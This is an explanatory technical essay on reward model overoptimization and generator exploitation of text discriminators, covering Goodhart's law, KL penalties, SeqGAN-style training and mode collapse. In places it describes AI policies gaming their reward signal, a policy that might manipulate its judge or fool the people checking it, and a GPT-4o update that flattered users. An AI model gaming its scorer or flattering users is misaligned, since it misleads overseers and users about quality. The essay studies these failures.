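# Reward model overoptimization and the exploitation of text discriminators

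## The claim that two failures are one

Developers can improve a language model's writing by training it to raise the score given by a reward model, a second neural network that predicts which of two responses a person would prefer. At first, the text improves as the score rises. If training goes on long enough, the score keeps rising while the text gets worse, a failure called reward model overoptimization.

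Developers of earlier text generators used a different scoring network called a discriminator, a classifier that learns to distinguish target text, usually written by humans, from the generator's output. The generator earns a high score when the discriminator classifies its output as target text. Discriminator exploitation occurs when the generator earns that score with text that does not resemble the target.

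Gao, Schulman and Hilton (2022), in *Scaling Laws for Reward Model Overoptimization*, treat the two failures as instances of a single failure. If they are right, what engineers learned about causes and remedies in one kind of training should apply to the other. Here, "judge" means either kind of scoring network, and "policy" means the language model in training, which is called the "generator" when the judge is a discriminator.

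### How a score trains a model

The training loop has three steps, which Lambert sets out in *Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback*, a textbook. The policy writes a response to a prompt. The judge reads the response and returns a number. An optimizer then adjusts the policy's parameters so that high-scoring responses become more probable, and the loop begins again with the adjusted policy, often for thousands of batches or more. This is reinforcement learning, and the usual update rule is the policy gradient:

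Δθ ∝ (R − b) ∇θ log πθ(y | x)

Here x is the prompt, y is the response, and πθ(y | x) is the probability that the policy with parameters θ gives to that response. The gradient term is the direction to move the parameters to make y more likely. R is the judge's score, and b is a baseline, often the average score of other responses. Suppose the policy writes four responses to one prompt and the judge scores them 3, 1, 1 and −1. The average is 1, so the update pushes the probability of the first response up and that of the last one down, and does not push the other two.

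Training aims to raise the average score, which is the sum over all possible responses of each response's probability times its score. The rule comes from differentiating this sum. Only the probabilities depend on θ, and the derivative of a probability equals the probability times the derivative of its logarithm. The gradient is therefore the average of R times ∇θ log πθ(y | x) over responses sampled from the policy. Subtracting a suitable baseline from R leaves this average unchanged and makes estimates of it less noisy.

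Discriminators became usable on text because the judge has to supply only one number per response. In image generation, a discriminator can pass a gradient back to the generator pixel by pixel, but text consists of discrete tokens, which the gradient cannot pass through. *SeqGAN* (Yu, Zhang and colleagues, 2016) instead treats the generator as a policy and the discriminator's score for a complete sequence as its reward. To assign credit to tokens in the middle of a sequence, it uses Monte Carlo search, which completes the unfinished text several times and averages the scores.

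A score also doesn't show why a response earned it. If the judge gave the first response a 3, the update makes responses with whatever trait earned that score more likely, whether the trait was accuracy or length. The AI safety nonprofit FAR.AI concluded in *AI Safety in a World of Vulnerable Machine Learning Systems* (2023) that when a judge supplies the training signal, exploiting the judge is part of the training objective.

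### Discriminators and reward models in use

In *Adversarial Learning for Neural Dialogue Generation*, Li, Monroe and colleagues (2017) trained one network to reply in conversation and a second, the discriminator, to tell those replies from human ones. They likened the discriminator to the human evaluator in a Turing test and used its output as the first network's reward. The resulting system gave better replies than earlier baselines on several metrics.

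A developer may want to optimize the answer to "How helpful is this response?", an example from OpenAI's *Measuring Goodhart's law*. Only a person who checks each response carefully can answer that, and training needs far more answers than people can give. The developer therefore collects a limited number of human preferences, trains a network called a reward model to predict them, and uses the predictions as the reward. Christiano, Leike and colleagues (2017), in *Deep Reinforcement Learning from Human Preferences*, showed that this can work with few comparisons, though they used simulated robots and Atari games instead of text. People watched pairs of clips one or two seconds long and chose the better one. With 900 such comparisons, in under an hour, a simulated robot learned to do backflips, a task for which the researchers had no ready-made reward function.

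Judges also differ in whether they keep learning. A frozen judge stays the same throughout policy training, so it scores the policy's last response by the same standard as its first. A co-trained judge is updated on the policy's new outputs as training proceeds. Reward models for language models are typically frozen and discriminators are typically co-trained, but neither choice is necessary. Christiano and colleagues, for example, kept collecting comparisons and updating their reward model throughout training. In co-training, a discriminator that improves too fast leaves the generator without a useful signal. *Right in the Right Way* (2026) first trains the discriminator alone for 20 steps, then updates it only when its accuracy on the generator's newest batch drops below a threshold.

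### How far a policy has moved

Researchers usually measure the amount of optimization by KL divergence (Kullback–Leibler divergence), which compares two probability distributions. For a policy π and a reference π_ref, normally the same model before reinforcement learning began, the definition is

KL(π ‖ π_ref) = Σ π(y | x) log [π(y | x) / π_ref(y | x)]

with the sum running over all responses y. The value is zero when the two distributions are identical, and with natural logarithms the unit is the nat. Nobody can sum over all possible responses, so practitioners sample some from the policy, compute how much likelier each is under the policy than under the reference, and average the logarithms.

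OpenAI illustrates the unit with a procedure that draws responses from the reference model until one falls in a chosen set, then keeps that one. The KL divergence of this procedure is −log p, where p is the probability that a single draw lands in the set. Keeping only the better half of responses gives a KL divergence of log 2, or about 0.7 nats. Ten nats corresponds to a set that the reference model hits about once in 22,000 draws.

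KL divergence can also serve as a penalty that limits optimization. The policy's reward then becomes the judge's score minus β_KL times the divergence, as Lambert explains in *Lecture 10*. A larger β_KL keeps the policy closer to its starting point, even when moving away would raise the judge's score.

Best-of-n sampling applies pressure without changing the policy's parameters at all. The policy writes n responses to a prompt, and the developer keeps the one that the judge scores highest. If ties are rare enough to ignore, the divergence has an exact formula:

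KL = log n − (n − 1)/n

Best-of-4 comes to about 0.6 nats, best-of-64 to about 3.2, and best-of-1,000 to about 5.9. Because the logarithm grows slowly, reaching 10 nats takes around 60,000 samples per prompt. OpenAI reported in its post that reinforcement learning could typically reach about 10 nats on tasks such as summarization before true quality began to fall.

Figures like these are more useful for comparing runs of one method than for comparing different methods. Gao and colleagues found that reinforcement learning requires far more KL divergence than best-of-n for the same gain in score. A policy can drift in ways unrelated to the reward, which adds KL without changing the score, and a small, targeted change can alter its behavior greatly while adding little KL. KL divergence, the number of training steps, the n in best-of-n, and the score gained are therefore all imperfect measures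 of "optimization pressure", meaning how strongly a procedure selects for the judge's score.

### Goodhart's law

The general principle behind overoptimization comes from economics. Charles Goodhart, writing about UK monetary policy, observed that a statistical regularity tends to collapse once someone relies on it for control. According to Lambert in *Lecture 9*, the popular wording, "When a measure becomes a target, it ceases to be a good measure", dates from a 1996 work by Hoskin.

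Lambert distinguishes overoptimization from overfitting. An overfitted model does well on its training examples and badly on new examples of the same task. An overoptimized policy earns high scores on new examples too, but those scores no longer reflect what users want. Overoptimization requires a misspecified reward, which the survey *Reward Hacking in the Era of Large Models* (2026) defines as one that fails to preserve the ordering of responses under the true objective. Almost any learned judge will misrank some pair of responses, so misspecification alone predicts little. The outcome depends on whether training leads the policy to find the misranked responses and produce them often.

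Gao and colleagues use a taxonomy by David Manheim and Scott Garrabrant to separate four ways in which this can happen. The mildest is regressional. Suppose the judge's score is true quality plus independent noise, both normally distributed with mean zero. Among responses with score s, the expected quality is

s × Var(quality) / [Var(quality) + Var(noise)]

If the two variances are equal, half of any gain in score is a gain in quality. Quality then falls short of the score, but it never declines as the score rises. Gao and colleagues did observe declines, so either the noise violates these assumptions or the declines have another cause.

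Gao and colleagues mainly suspected extremal Goodhart, in which the policy produces text unlike anything in the judge's training data and the correlations in that data no longer hold. For example, longer answers may be better at every length in the training data but not at the greater lengths the policy reaches. In causal Goodhart, length and quality are correlated only because informative answers tend to be long, so padding an answer adds length without information. Adversarial Goodhart requires a policy that manipulates the judge. Gao and colleagues thought their 2022 models were too weak to do this, and they warned against extrapolating their results to models that could.

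It can be hard to tell which measure failed, as one commercial case shows. On April 25, 2025, OpenAI released an update to its GPT-4o model that endorsed nearly anything users told it, and withdrew it three days later. By Lambert's account, training had included a reward model built on users' thumbs-up and thumbs-down ratings, and this signal overpowered the primary rewards. Offline benchmarks looked good and users in A/B tests preferred the new version, although expert testers thought it "felt off". The reward model may have predicted the ratings well, and the ratings themselves may have been at fault. Gao and colleagues treat the gap between a reward model and human labels as a separate problem from the gap between those labels and what people actually intend, and their experiments cover only the first.

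### The claim in six premises

Gao and colleagues link the two failures in the opening paragraph of their paper. They write that Goodhart's law arises in machine learning with objectives provided by "static learned models, such as discriminators and reward models", and they call the result overoptimization. The word "static" restricts this statement to models that stay fixed. The paper groups discriminators with reward models but offers no measurements to support the grouping, since all its experiments use reward models. The full claim, that the two failures are the same and that only restraint limits them, needs six premises.

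1. Both methods have the same structure. Chi, Wu and colleagues (2025), in *Black-Box On-Policy Distillation of Large Language Models*, used a discriminator to train small models to imitate GPT-5-Chat, and they did it with existing reinforcement learning software. The small model took the place of the policy and the discriminator that of the reward model. There is a mathematical link as well. The survey *Reward Models in Deep Reinforcement Learning* (2025) describes a result by Finn and colleagues in which one method of learning rewards from demonstrations becomes adversarial training, with the reward model as a component of the discriminator.

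2. Generators did exploit text discriminators. Bad text from a generator is not enough to establish this. A discriminator that rejects nearly everything also produces bad text, because the generator learns nothing from it, and so does a generator that collapses into a few kinds of output. Exploitation requires a high score for text that does not resemble the target.

3. Policies pushed against reward models show the same pattern, with the score up and quality down. Testing this takes two numbers: the proxy score, which training raises, and a gold score, which stands for true quality and which training leaves alone.

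4. The two kinds of policy find the same kinds of error. One policy might pad its answers while another finds strings of nonsense that happen to score well. Both would count as exploitation, yet a remedy for the padding might do nothing about the nonsense.

5. Limited optimization pressure is all that prevents this in ordinary training. The strong word is "all". The premise fails if something else, such as a more accurate judge, also does a substantial part of the work.

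6. The judge is exploitable because it is fixed. The idea goes back at least to Christiano and colleagues, who tried training a reward model only on comparisons from the start of a run. In the video game Pong, the resulting agent sometimes learned to avoid losing points without learning to score them, and it played extremely long rallies that repeated the same sequence. Chi and colleagues likewise attribute reward hacking to judges that stay fixed while the policy changes. FAR.AI is less confident in the remedy: a policy may find new errors faster than people can correct them, or it may learn to fool the people.

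The premises can fail separately. Two training methods with the same structure may still break down for different reasons, so the first premise could be true and the conclusion false. The last two premises also constrain each other. If a judge is exploitable only because it is fixed, then updating it should prevent exploitation even under heavy optimization, and restraint is one of several safeguards. If policies also exploit co-trained judges, exploitation has another cause and restraint matters more. The following sections test the six premises in order.

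## What a discriminator and a reward model each measure

Premise 1 is right that a discriminator can replace a reward model without any change to the training loop. But what each model's score measures depends on the pairs of responses it was trained on. Because the two models learn from different pairs, their scores measure different things even when neither model makes errors.

### One loss for both judges

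To turn people's choices between two responses into scores, developers usually rely on the Bradley–Terry model, a statistical model of paired comparisons from 1952. It gives the probability that a person prefers response y₁ to response y₂ as

P(y₁ preferred to y₂) = σ(r(x, y₁) − r(x, y₂)), where σ(z) = 1 / (1 + e^(−z))

and r is the judge's score. Equal scores predict an even split. A gap of 1 predicts that 73% of people will prefer the higher-scoring response, and a gap of 2.77 predicts 94%. To fit the scores, developers minimize the average of

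loss = −log σ(r(x, y_w) − r(x, y_l))

over all pairs, where y_w is the preferred response and y_l the rejected one. A gap of 2.77 in the right direction costs 0.06, and the same gap in the wrong direction costs 2.83. Only differences between scores enter the loss, so adding a constant to every response to a prompt changes none of the predictions. Rafailov, Sharma and colleagues (2023), in *Direct Preference Optimization*, prove that such a constant does not change the best policy under a KL penalty either.

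The loss works equally well when no person has chosen the winner. Chi and colleagues used it to train their discriminator, with the teacher's response as y_w and the student's as y_l. They also tried the older cross-entropy loss, which trains a classifier to label each response separately as teacher or student text. On their main test set, a student with 3 billion parameters scored 48.9 with the Bradley–Terry discriminator, 47.9 with the cross-entropy one, and 47.5 when trained only to imitate the teacher's responses.

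One network can learn from both kinds of pairs at once. In *Reward learning from human preferences and demonstrations in Atari*, Ibarz, Leike and colleagues (2018) trained a reward model on comparisons between short clips of an agent's play, most of them labeled by a program that knew the true game score. In some runs they also paired each early clip of the agent with a random clip from a human demonstration and automatically marked the demonstration as preferred. An initial batch of 500 comparisons yielded 1,000 of these extra pairs. Such pairs are the kind that trains a discriminator, but the network and the loss stayed the same. Ibarz and colleagues call this variant closely related to generative adversarial imitation learning, which uses a discriminator's output as the reward. In the game Private Eye, learning from preferences seriously hurt the agent's performance unless the automatic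 pairs were included.

### The score of an ideal discriminator

Ma, Lahrichi and colleagues (2026), in *Persistent Negatives for Adversarial Black-Box On-Policy Distillation*, work out what score a discriminator reaches if it has unlimited data and can represent any function. Fix a prompt, and let p(y) be the probability that the target source writes response y and q(y) the probability that the generator does. Each training pair contains one draw from each. A pair made up of responses i and j can arise in two ways: the target wrote i and the generator wrote j, with probability p(i)q(j), or the reverse, with probability p(j)q(i). If d is the score of i minus the score of j, these pairs contribute

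p(i)q(j) log(1 + e^(−d)) + p(j)q(i) log(1 + e^d)

to the average loss. Setting the derivative to zero gives

d = log [p(i)q(j) / (p(j)q(i))]

At this gap, σ(d) equals the share of such pairs in which i really was the target's response. A single score meets the condition for every pair of responses at once:

r*(y) = log [p(y) / q(y)] + c

where c is the same for all responses to the prompt. The ideal discriminator therefore measures how much likelier a response is under the target than under the generator.

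Ma and colleagues illustrate this with two possible responses, A and B. The target produces A 80% of the time and B 20%, and the generator does the opposite. A pair has A from the target and B from the generator with probability 0.8 × 0.8 = 0.64, and the reverse with probability 0.2 × 0.2 = 0.04. The first kind of pair is 16 times as likely, so the ideal discriminator scores A above B by log 16, or about 2.77.

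With the cross-entropy loss, the ideal output is p/(p + q). *Distribution Matching Distillation for Continuous Diffusion Language Models* (2026) restates this result from the 2014 paper that introduced adversarial training. Here the output is 0.8 for A and 0.2 for B, so their log-odds also differ by log 16.

Because q is in the denominator, the score changes whenever the generator does. It also changes if developers mix older generator text into the discriminator's training pairs, as Ma and colleagues do. Once the generator matches the target, p/q equals 1 for every response, so the ideal score is the same for all of them. Each score then equals the average, R − b in the policy gradient is zero, and training stops by itself. *Learning in Implicit Generative Models* (2016) describes the generator's whole task as driving p/q to 1.

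The resting point is less reliable in practice for two reasons. First, it exists only if someone keeps retraining the discriminator on the generator's new text. Second, many current optimizers, including the one Ma and colleagues use, divide the scores for each prompt by their standard deviation. When a discriminator gives almost the same score to every text, the remaining differences are mostly noise, and the division makes them as large as real differences.

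Trained discriminators also fall short of the ideal. The ratio can grow without bound where one source produces text that the other never does. This is a known cause of instability, according to *Relative Density Ratio Optimization for Stable and Statistically Consistent Model Alignment* (2026). Text that neither source produces never appears in the training pairs, so the discriminator's score for it is a guess. The ideal case is still useful to analyze because any failure that remains in it cannot come from the discriminator's errors.

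### A preference has no resting point

Now suppose people compare A and B directly, and 16 of every 17 prefer A. An exact Bradley–Terry reward model also scores A above B by log 16. At this point, one small training step on either the discriminator's score or the reward model's score would change the policy in the same way.

Once the policy has changed, the discriminator and the reward model respond differently to retraining. When the policy writes A 80% of the time, retraining the discriminator on new pairs reduces its gap to zero. Retraining the reward model on new human comparisons can correct its errors, but it leaves the correct gap of log 16 unchanged, because the number of people who prefer A does not depend on how often the policy writes it.

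Matching a target can also conflict with satisfying a preference. Rafailov and colleagues point out that developers want a model to know about a misconception that half of all people hold, but not to state it in half of its answers. Suppose the target text contains the misconception half the time and the generator has learned to state it only 10% of the time. The ratios are 0.5/0.1 for the misconception and 0.5/0.9 for the correct answer, so an ideal discriminator scores the misconception higher by log 9, about 2.2. Training on that score would make the generator state the misconception more often. Ibarz and colleagues saw a related effect in the racing game Enduro, where human demonstrations made the agent worse, which they attributed to the demonstrator's relatively poor play.

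An exact preference reward may not exist, however. If three people rank three responses A-B-C, B-C-A and C-A-B, then two thirds of them prefer A to B, two thirds prefer B to C, and two thirds prefer C to A. *Direct Density Ratio Optimization* (2025) proves that no Bradley–Terry reward fits such a cycle. The three score gaps would have to be equal and add up to zero, so each would be zero, which predicts an even split. A discriminator's target is better defined in this respect, because the log-ratio score fits all of its training pairs, so they can never form a cycle.

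### The policy that a KL penalty selects

How far a policy goes in favoring A depends on the KL penalty. For one prompt, the penalized objective is the sum over responses of

π(y) [r(y) − β_KL log(π(y) / π_ref(y))]

Rafailov and colleagues find its maximum in a few lines. Dividing by β_KL and moving the score inside the logarithm gives

−Σ π(y) log [π(y) / (π_ref(y) exp(r(y)/β_KL))]

The denominator is not a probability distribution, because it does not sum to one. Dividing it by its own sum, Z, makes it one. Call the result π*. The objective is then log Z − KL(π ‖ π*), and since Z does not depend on π, the best policy is the one that makes the divergence zero:

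π*(y) = π_ref(y) exp(r(y)/β_KL) / Z

The optimum multiplies each response's starting probability by exp(score/β_KL), then rescales the results so they sum to 1. *RL with KL penalties is better viewed as Bayesian inference* (Korbak, Perez and Buckley, 2022) interprets this as Bayes' rule, with the starting model as the prior and the exponentiated score as the evidence.

In the A/B example, the generator starts with odds of 1 to 4 for A. If we freeze the ideal discriminator, whose gap between A and B is log 16, the optimal policy multiplies those odds by 16 raised to the power 1/β_KL. With β_KL = 1, the odds become 4 to 1, which matches the target's 80% and 20% exactly. With β_KL = 0.5, the multiplier is 256, the odds become 64 to 1, and A's probability rises to about 98.5%. As β_KL approaches zero, A's probability tends to 100%. The discriminator correctly measured how the generator differed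 from the target at the start, but a weak penalty lets the policy apply that correction more than once.

*Self-Play Fine-Tuning Converts Weak Language Models to Strong Language Models* (Chen, Deng and colleagues, 2024) proves that, more generally, the optimum is proportional to q(y) × [p(y)/q(y)]^(1/β_KL), which reproduces p only when the exponent is 1.

Deng, Bakhtin and colleagues (2020), in *Residual Energy-Based Models for Text Generation*, applied a frozen discriminator to real text at this weight. They trained a classifier to tell human text from a fixed language model's output, then sampled several continuations from the model and picked one at random, with probability proportional to exp(score). The combined system predicted held-out books and news better than language models of similar total size, and human raters preferred its text. A frozen text discriminator can therefore improve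 a generator when its score has the right weight. Best-of-n sampling has no such weight to set, because it always keeps the top-scoring response. In the A/B example, it returns A unless all n samples are B, so A's share is 79% at n = 7 and 99% at n = 20.

Retraining the discriminator changes the effect of a weak KL penalty. If the discriminator always reflects the current policy, its score is log(p/π). Substituting this score into the formula gives a policy proportional to p^(1/(1 + β_KL)) × π_ref^(β_KL/(1 + β_KL)). The table shows how often the policy writes A in each case.

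| β_KL | Frozen ideal discriminator, or an exact preference reward with the same gap | Ideal discriminator retrained continuously |
|---|---|---|
| 2 | 50% | 39% |
| 1 | 80% | 50% |
| 0.5 | 98.5% | 61% |
| 0.1 | over 99.9% | 76% |
| near 0 | 100% | 80% |

Weakening the KL penalty eventually moves the policy past the target if the discriminator is frozen, but only up to the target if the discriminator is continuously retrained. This helps explain how Ma and colleagues could train with a KL coefficient of only 0.001, although their optimizer rescales scores, so the figure is not directly comparable with the β_KL in the table.

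Retraining also has to be frequent. Suppose a developer trains the policy to its optimum in each round, then retrains the discriminator and resets the reference to the new policy. At β_KL = 0.5, A's share alternates between 20% and 98.5% indefinitely. Below 0.5, the swings grow. Chen and colleagues likewise note that a larger penalty makes their training more stable as the model nears the target.

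Their method, SPIN, shows how similar the two kinds of training can be. Rafailov and colleagues had rearranged the formula for the optimum to express the reward as β_KL log(π*/π_ref) plus a constant. Their method, direct preference optimization (DPO), puts this expression into the Bradley–Terry loss and trains the policy directly on preference pairs, without a separate reward model. SPIN has the same final objective, but the preferred response comes from a fixed set of examples and the rejected one from the model's previous version. Chen and colleagues tested SPIN on a 7-billion-parameter model, using examples from dialogues that OpenAI's models had generated. The model had already trained on these dialogues, but SPIN raised its average on six benchmarks from 58.14 to 63.16. The first round added 2.66 points, the second 1.32, and later rounds less. In theory SPIN stops once the model matches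 the example responses, and Chen and colleagues acknowledge that this limits what it can achieve. The shrinking gains are consistent with that explanation, though gains shrink in most kinds of training.

### Overshoot and true reward

With only two responses, overshoot looks mild because A is already the target's most likely response. Adding a third response makes it worse. Suppose the target produces A, B and C with probabilities 0.8, 0.19 and 0.01, and the generator starts at 0.2, 0.7999 and 0.0001. C is rare in the target but a hundred times rarer in the generator, so it gets the highest score. With the ideal discriminator frozen, β_KL = 1 still reproduces the target. At 0.5, C makes up 24% of the output. At 0.25, it makes up more than 99%, although the target produces it only 1% of the time, and the policy's average score is higher than at either larger value of β_KL.

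No fixed score could prevent this overshoot, because a score applies to one response at a time, while "write A 80% of the time" describes a whole distribution. If A scores higher than B, always writing A gets the highest average score, and if they score the same, every mixture gets the same average. A KL penalty can make the right mixture optimal, but only at one particular weight. Real frozen discriminators also make errors. For example, the student that Chi and colleagues trained against one drifted into very long responses. A failed run alone therefore doesn't show how much of the damage came from overshoot and how much from the discriminator's errors.

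A preference reward behaves differently if the aim is to raise the average quality of single responses. Let u(y) be the true reward. As the penalty weakens, 1/β_KL rises, and differentiating the formula for the optimal policy gives

d(average of u) / d(1/β_KL) = Cov(u, r)

where the covariance is taken over the responses that the policy currently writes. If the reward model is exact, r equals u and the right-hand side is the variance of u, which is never negative. More optimization then never lowers true reward. For true reward to fall, the covariance has to be negative, and that requires at least one pair of responses in which the worse one has the higher score.

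Overrated responses have little effect on the covariance while the policy rarely generates them. As the KL penalty weakens, the factor exp(r/β_KL) can make them common, no matter how rare they were at the start.

Premise 1 therefore holds for the loop and the loss, but not for what the discriminator and the reward model measure. A frozen discriminator can fail through overshoot alone, but if average true reward falls during optimization against a reward model, some of that model's scores must be wrong.

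### Loss of diversity under an exact reward

Korbak and colleagues would object that even an exact reward can do harm. Without a penalty, the policy that maximizes the average score puts all its probability on the best response, or on the few that tie for best. They stress that this collapse is a separate problem from error in the reward, because nobody wants a language model that can write only one response, even if that response really is the best. They concede that a single best output might be enough for translation or summarization, though a model with a full distribution can still give useful estimates of its own uncertainty.

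Xiao, Li and colleagues (2024) illustrate the objection in *On the Algorithmic Bias of Aligning Large Language Models with RLHF*. If 51% of people prefer one response and 49% the other, an exact reward model scores the first only 0.04 higher, but a policy trained without a KL penalty always gives the majority's choice. With a penalty, the policy reproduces the 51–49 split only if β_KL is 1 and the starting model is indifferent between the two responses. If β_KL is 0.01 instead, the policy gives the majority's choice 98% of the time. With β_KL = 1 and a starting model that favors the majority's choice 9 to 1, the policy still gives that choice about 90% of the time.

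Xiao and colleagues replace the KL penalty with a bonus for spreading probability widely, which in theory makes the policy match people's preferences exactly. In practice, the bonus also spread probability over nonsense. One model's perplexity, a measure of how unpredictable its text is, was above 2,300, compared with about 7 after standard training. They had to use the starting model again to mark which responses counted as normal text. With that correction, the mismatch between the policy's preferences and the reward model's was 29% to 41% smaller than after standard training.

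Other work also attributes collapse to the objective. *Expected Return Causes Outcome-Level Mode Collapse in Reinforcement Learning* (2026) argues that maximizing average reward creates pressure toward collapse, which a KL penalty only counteracts. It proposes dividing each reward by the probability of the outcome that earned it. *Binary Rewards and Reinforcement Learning* (2026) adds that real networks may be unable to represent a policy that is both varied and always correct. Suppose one reachable policy repeats a few answers, is correct 99% of the time and is 5 nats from the starting model, while a more varied one is correct 95% of the time and is 1 nat away. The repetitive policy scores better for any β_KL below 0.01.

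The objection holds wherever people want variety. Variety is a property of the whole distribution, so a reward for single responses cannot express it, and in those cases even an exact reward model has the same flaw as a frozen discriminator. But lost variety cannot explain the decline that Gao and colleagues measured, because their gold score averages the quality of single responses. If their proxy had been exact, that average would have kept rising even as the policy collapsed onto one response.

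## What went wrong between text generators and discriminators

Premise 2 is that generators exploited text discriminators. Most of the relevant experiments date from 2016 to 2020, when researchers trained small text generators in generative adversarial networks (GANs). Many of these generators wrote badly, but exploitation was only one possible cause. The discriminator could also reject everything the generator wrote (dominance), the generator could end up producing only a few outputs (mode collapse), or the two networks could keep reacting to each other without progress (cycling).

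### How SeqGAN-style training worked

Language models ordinarily learn by maximum likelihood, which means adjusting their parameters to make each next word in human text more probable. During this training, the model predicts each word from the human-written words before it, but in use it predicts from its own earlier output, including any mistakes. Researchers named this mismatch exposure bias and suspected that it made generated text incoherent. A GAN avoids it because the generator trains on its own sentences.

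Most text GANs followed the recipe of SeqGAN:

1. Developers pretrain the generator on human text by maximum likelihood.
2. The generator writes a batch of sentences, sampling one word at a time.
3. The discriminator scores several completions of each partial sentence, called rollouts, and their average becomes the latest word's reward.
4. A policy-gradient update makes words with above-average rewards more probable.
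5. The discriminator trains on human sentences and the generator's new ones, and the loop returns to step 2.

Suppose the generator has written "The company's shares" and adds "rose". Four rollouts from there score 0.7, 0.6, 0.5 and 0.2, which average 0.5. If the baseline is 0.3, the update makes "rose" more probable in that position. If the generator had added "Tuesday" instead and the rollouts averaged 0.1, the update would make "Tuesday" less probable. This procedure takes a lot of computation. With 16 rollouts after each of the first 19 words, the generator has to write 304 endings for one 20-word sentence.

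### The comparison with maximum likelihood

Yu and colleagues reported that SeqGAN beat maximum likelihood training, and several later GANs reported further gains. *Language GANs Falling Short* (Caccia, Larochelle and colleagues, 2018) showed that these comparisons had measured quality and ignored variety. In one standard test, researchers used a fixed network with random parameters in place of a human author and scored each generator by how probable its sentences were under that network. Another test used BLEU, which here measures how many of a sample's short word sequences also occur in a collection of human text. A generator that only repeats one good sentence scores very well on both tests.

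Lowering the temperature of any language model can trade variety for quality. The temperature is a number T that divides the model's raw word scores before they become probabilities. If one word is three times as probable as another at T = 1, it is nine times as probable at T = 0.5. At T = 0 the model always picks the most probable word. When Caccia and colleagues sampled a news model at T = 0, it produced the same sentence about a company's share price every time.

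Lowering the temperature of a maximum likelihood model erased the GANs' lead over it. On the test with the artificial author, where lower scores are better, the model scored 9.40 at T = 1, compared with 8.74 for SeqGAN and 6.91 for the best later GAN. At T = 0.4, it scored 5.50. At T = 0.001, where it repeats a single sequence, it scored 4.58, the best result.

For a fairer comparison, Caccia and colleagues sampled each model at many temperatures and plotted quality against variety. They also built a GAN that combined improvements from several earlier papers, and tried 300 configurations of it on each dataset. The maximum likelihood model got a sixth as many trials, but it still beat every GAN trained with reinforcement learning at every level of variety. On news text, for example, the maximum likelihood model at T = 0.8 had a BLEU score of 0.32 for five-word sequences, compared with 0.27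 for LeakGAN, one of the stronger GANs. Its output was also more varied, with a self-BLEU (a measure of how much a model's sentences overlap with one another) of 0.41, compared with 0.51 for LeakGAN.

The best configurations of their GAN had the smallest learning rate and long pretraining, so adversarial training worked best when it changed the generator least. That could be because longer training led the generator to exploit the discriminator, but it could equally be because the discriminator's scores were useless and each update only damaged what the generator had learned in pretraining.

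### Discriminator dominance

Discriminators could easily recognize machine-generated text. *ColdGANs* (Scialom, Dray and colleagues, 2020) cites accuracies of around 97% for discriminators that judged long articles or summaries. An accurate discriminator can still train a generator poorly, because the policy gradient depends only on differences between the scores of generated texts.

Suppose eight sampled sentences score 0.0010, 0.0011, 0.0012, 0.0015, 0.0016, 0.0017, 0.0019 and 0.0020. The average is 0.0015, so no sentence differs from it by more than 0.0005. If the scores had ranged from 0.2 to 0.8 around an average of 0.5, training would have reinforced the best sentence 600 times as strongly.

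Developers can scale up small differences between the discriminator's scores, but this helps only if the differences reflect the quality of the text. The discriminator's training does little to ensure that they do. Under the cross-entropy loss, scoring a generated sentence at 0.002 instead of 0.001 increases the loss by about 0.001. Once the discriminator has classified two sentences as machine text, ranking the better one higher barely reduces its loss.

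Even an exact score wouldn't rescue a generator that starts out badly enough. If the reward is exactly p(y)/q(y), the ratio of a sentence's probability in human text to its probability under the generator, the average policy-gradient update is

Σ q(y) × [p(y)/q(y)] × ∇ log q(y) = Σ p(y) ∇ log q(y)

The right-hand side is the maximum likelihood update, as *Training Language GANs from Scratch* (de Masson d'Autume, Rosca and colleagues, 2019) points out, crediting earlier work. So the two kinds of training can be identical on average. But maximum likelihood draws its examples from human text, while the GAN has to find good sentences among its own. If one in a million of the generator's sentences could pass as human, only about one in every 2,000 batches of 512 contains such a sentence. In the rest, nearly every reward is close to zero.

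Pretraining was the usual way around this problem. De Masson d'Autume and colleagues quote an earlier evaluation that found text GANs "barely achieve non-random results" without it. They tried to do without pretraining in their own system, ScratchGAN. They reasoned that a generator rewarded only for complete sentences would have nothing to learn from early on, when the discriminator can easily identify all of them as fake.

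ScratchGAN's discriminator therefore scores the sentence after every word. A sentence that stops making sense at the sixth word can still be rewarded for its first five. Scialom and colleagues found that discriminators became more accurate as they saw more of a text, so short openings are harder to classify. Each word's reward is 2D − 1, where D is the discriminator's estimate of the probability that the text so far is human, so rewards run from −1 to 1. A word also gets partial credit for the rewards that follow it. In the best configuration for news text, the discount factor was 0.23, so the next word's reward counted for 23% and the one after that for about 5%, and the generator learned mostly from immediate feedback.

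De Masson d'Autume and colleagues made two other main changes. They used batches of at least 512 sentences to make the policy gradient less noisy, and they regularized the discriminator to keep it from simply memorizing the human examples.

ScratchGAN's generator began by producing strings of unrelated words and ended with text that mostly looked like sentences, though the meaning was often unclear. Its distance from real news text was 0.015, measured by comparing numerical representations of whole sentences, against 0.084 for a SeqGAN-like system without pretraining. By the same measure, it did slightly better than maximum likelihood on Wikipedia text. It did worse than the maximum likelihood model on perplexity, scoring 154 to that model's 42 on news text, while a random model scored 5,725. Maximum likelihood training has an advantage on that test because it minimizes perplexity directly,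 but de Masson d'Autume and colleagues also acknowledge that ScratchGAN's samples were less varied and less grammatical.

Their failed experiments fit the diagnosis that the discriminator overpowered the generator. Training the discriminator for five steps per generator step did not work. On a small dataset, the discriminator quickly memorized the training text. Starting the generator against a simple discriminator and switching to a complex one later also failed, and they suspected this was because two networks trained apart are rarely well matched.

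Dominance was only part of the problem. The larger batches improved ScratchGAN more than any other change did. They average out noise in the policy gradient, and that noise would slow learning even if the discriminator's scores were informative. Caccia and colleagues also put most of the blame on the difficulty of optimizing over discrete text, and concluded that exposure bias, which GANs were supposed to solve, did less harm than adversarial training itself.

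### Mode collapse

Caccia and colleagues found that most of the official code for earlier text GANs was prone to extreme mode collapse, which made the published results hard to reproduce. TextGAN was the clearest case they measured. On news text, its self-BLEU for five-word sequences was 0.96, compared with 0.24 for human text, so its sentences were nearly copies of one another.

Other GANs failed without collapsing. SeqGAN's self-BLEU on the same data was 0.27, about as low as that of human text, but its BLEU was only 0.09, compared with 0.23 for human text. Its sentences were varied, but few of them made sense. One contains the words "where we are when they were the heads, and when she's name".

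Smaller losses of variety seem to have been common. Caccia and colleagues found that the entropy of their own GAN, a measure of how evenly a model spreads its probability, fell sharply as soon as adversarial training began. An earlier paper had proposed raising the temperature during training to keep the output varied. But when Caccia and colleagues trained 30 GANs that differed only in training temperature, the generators adapted to higher temperatures by concentrating their probabilities, which made them less varied than before at normal temperature.

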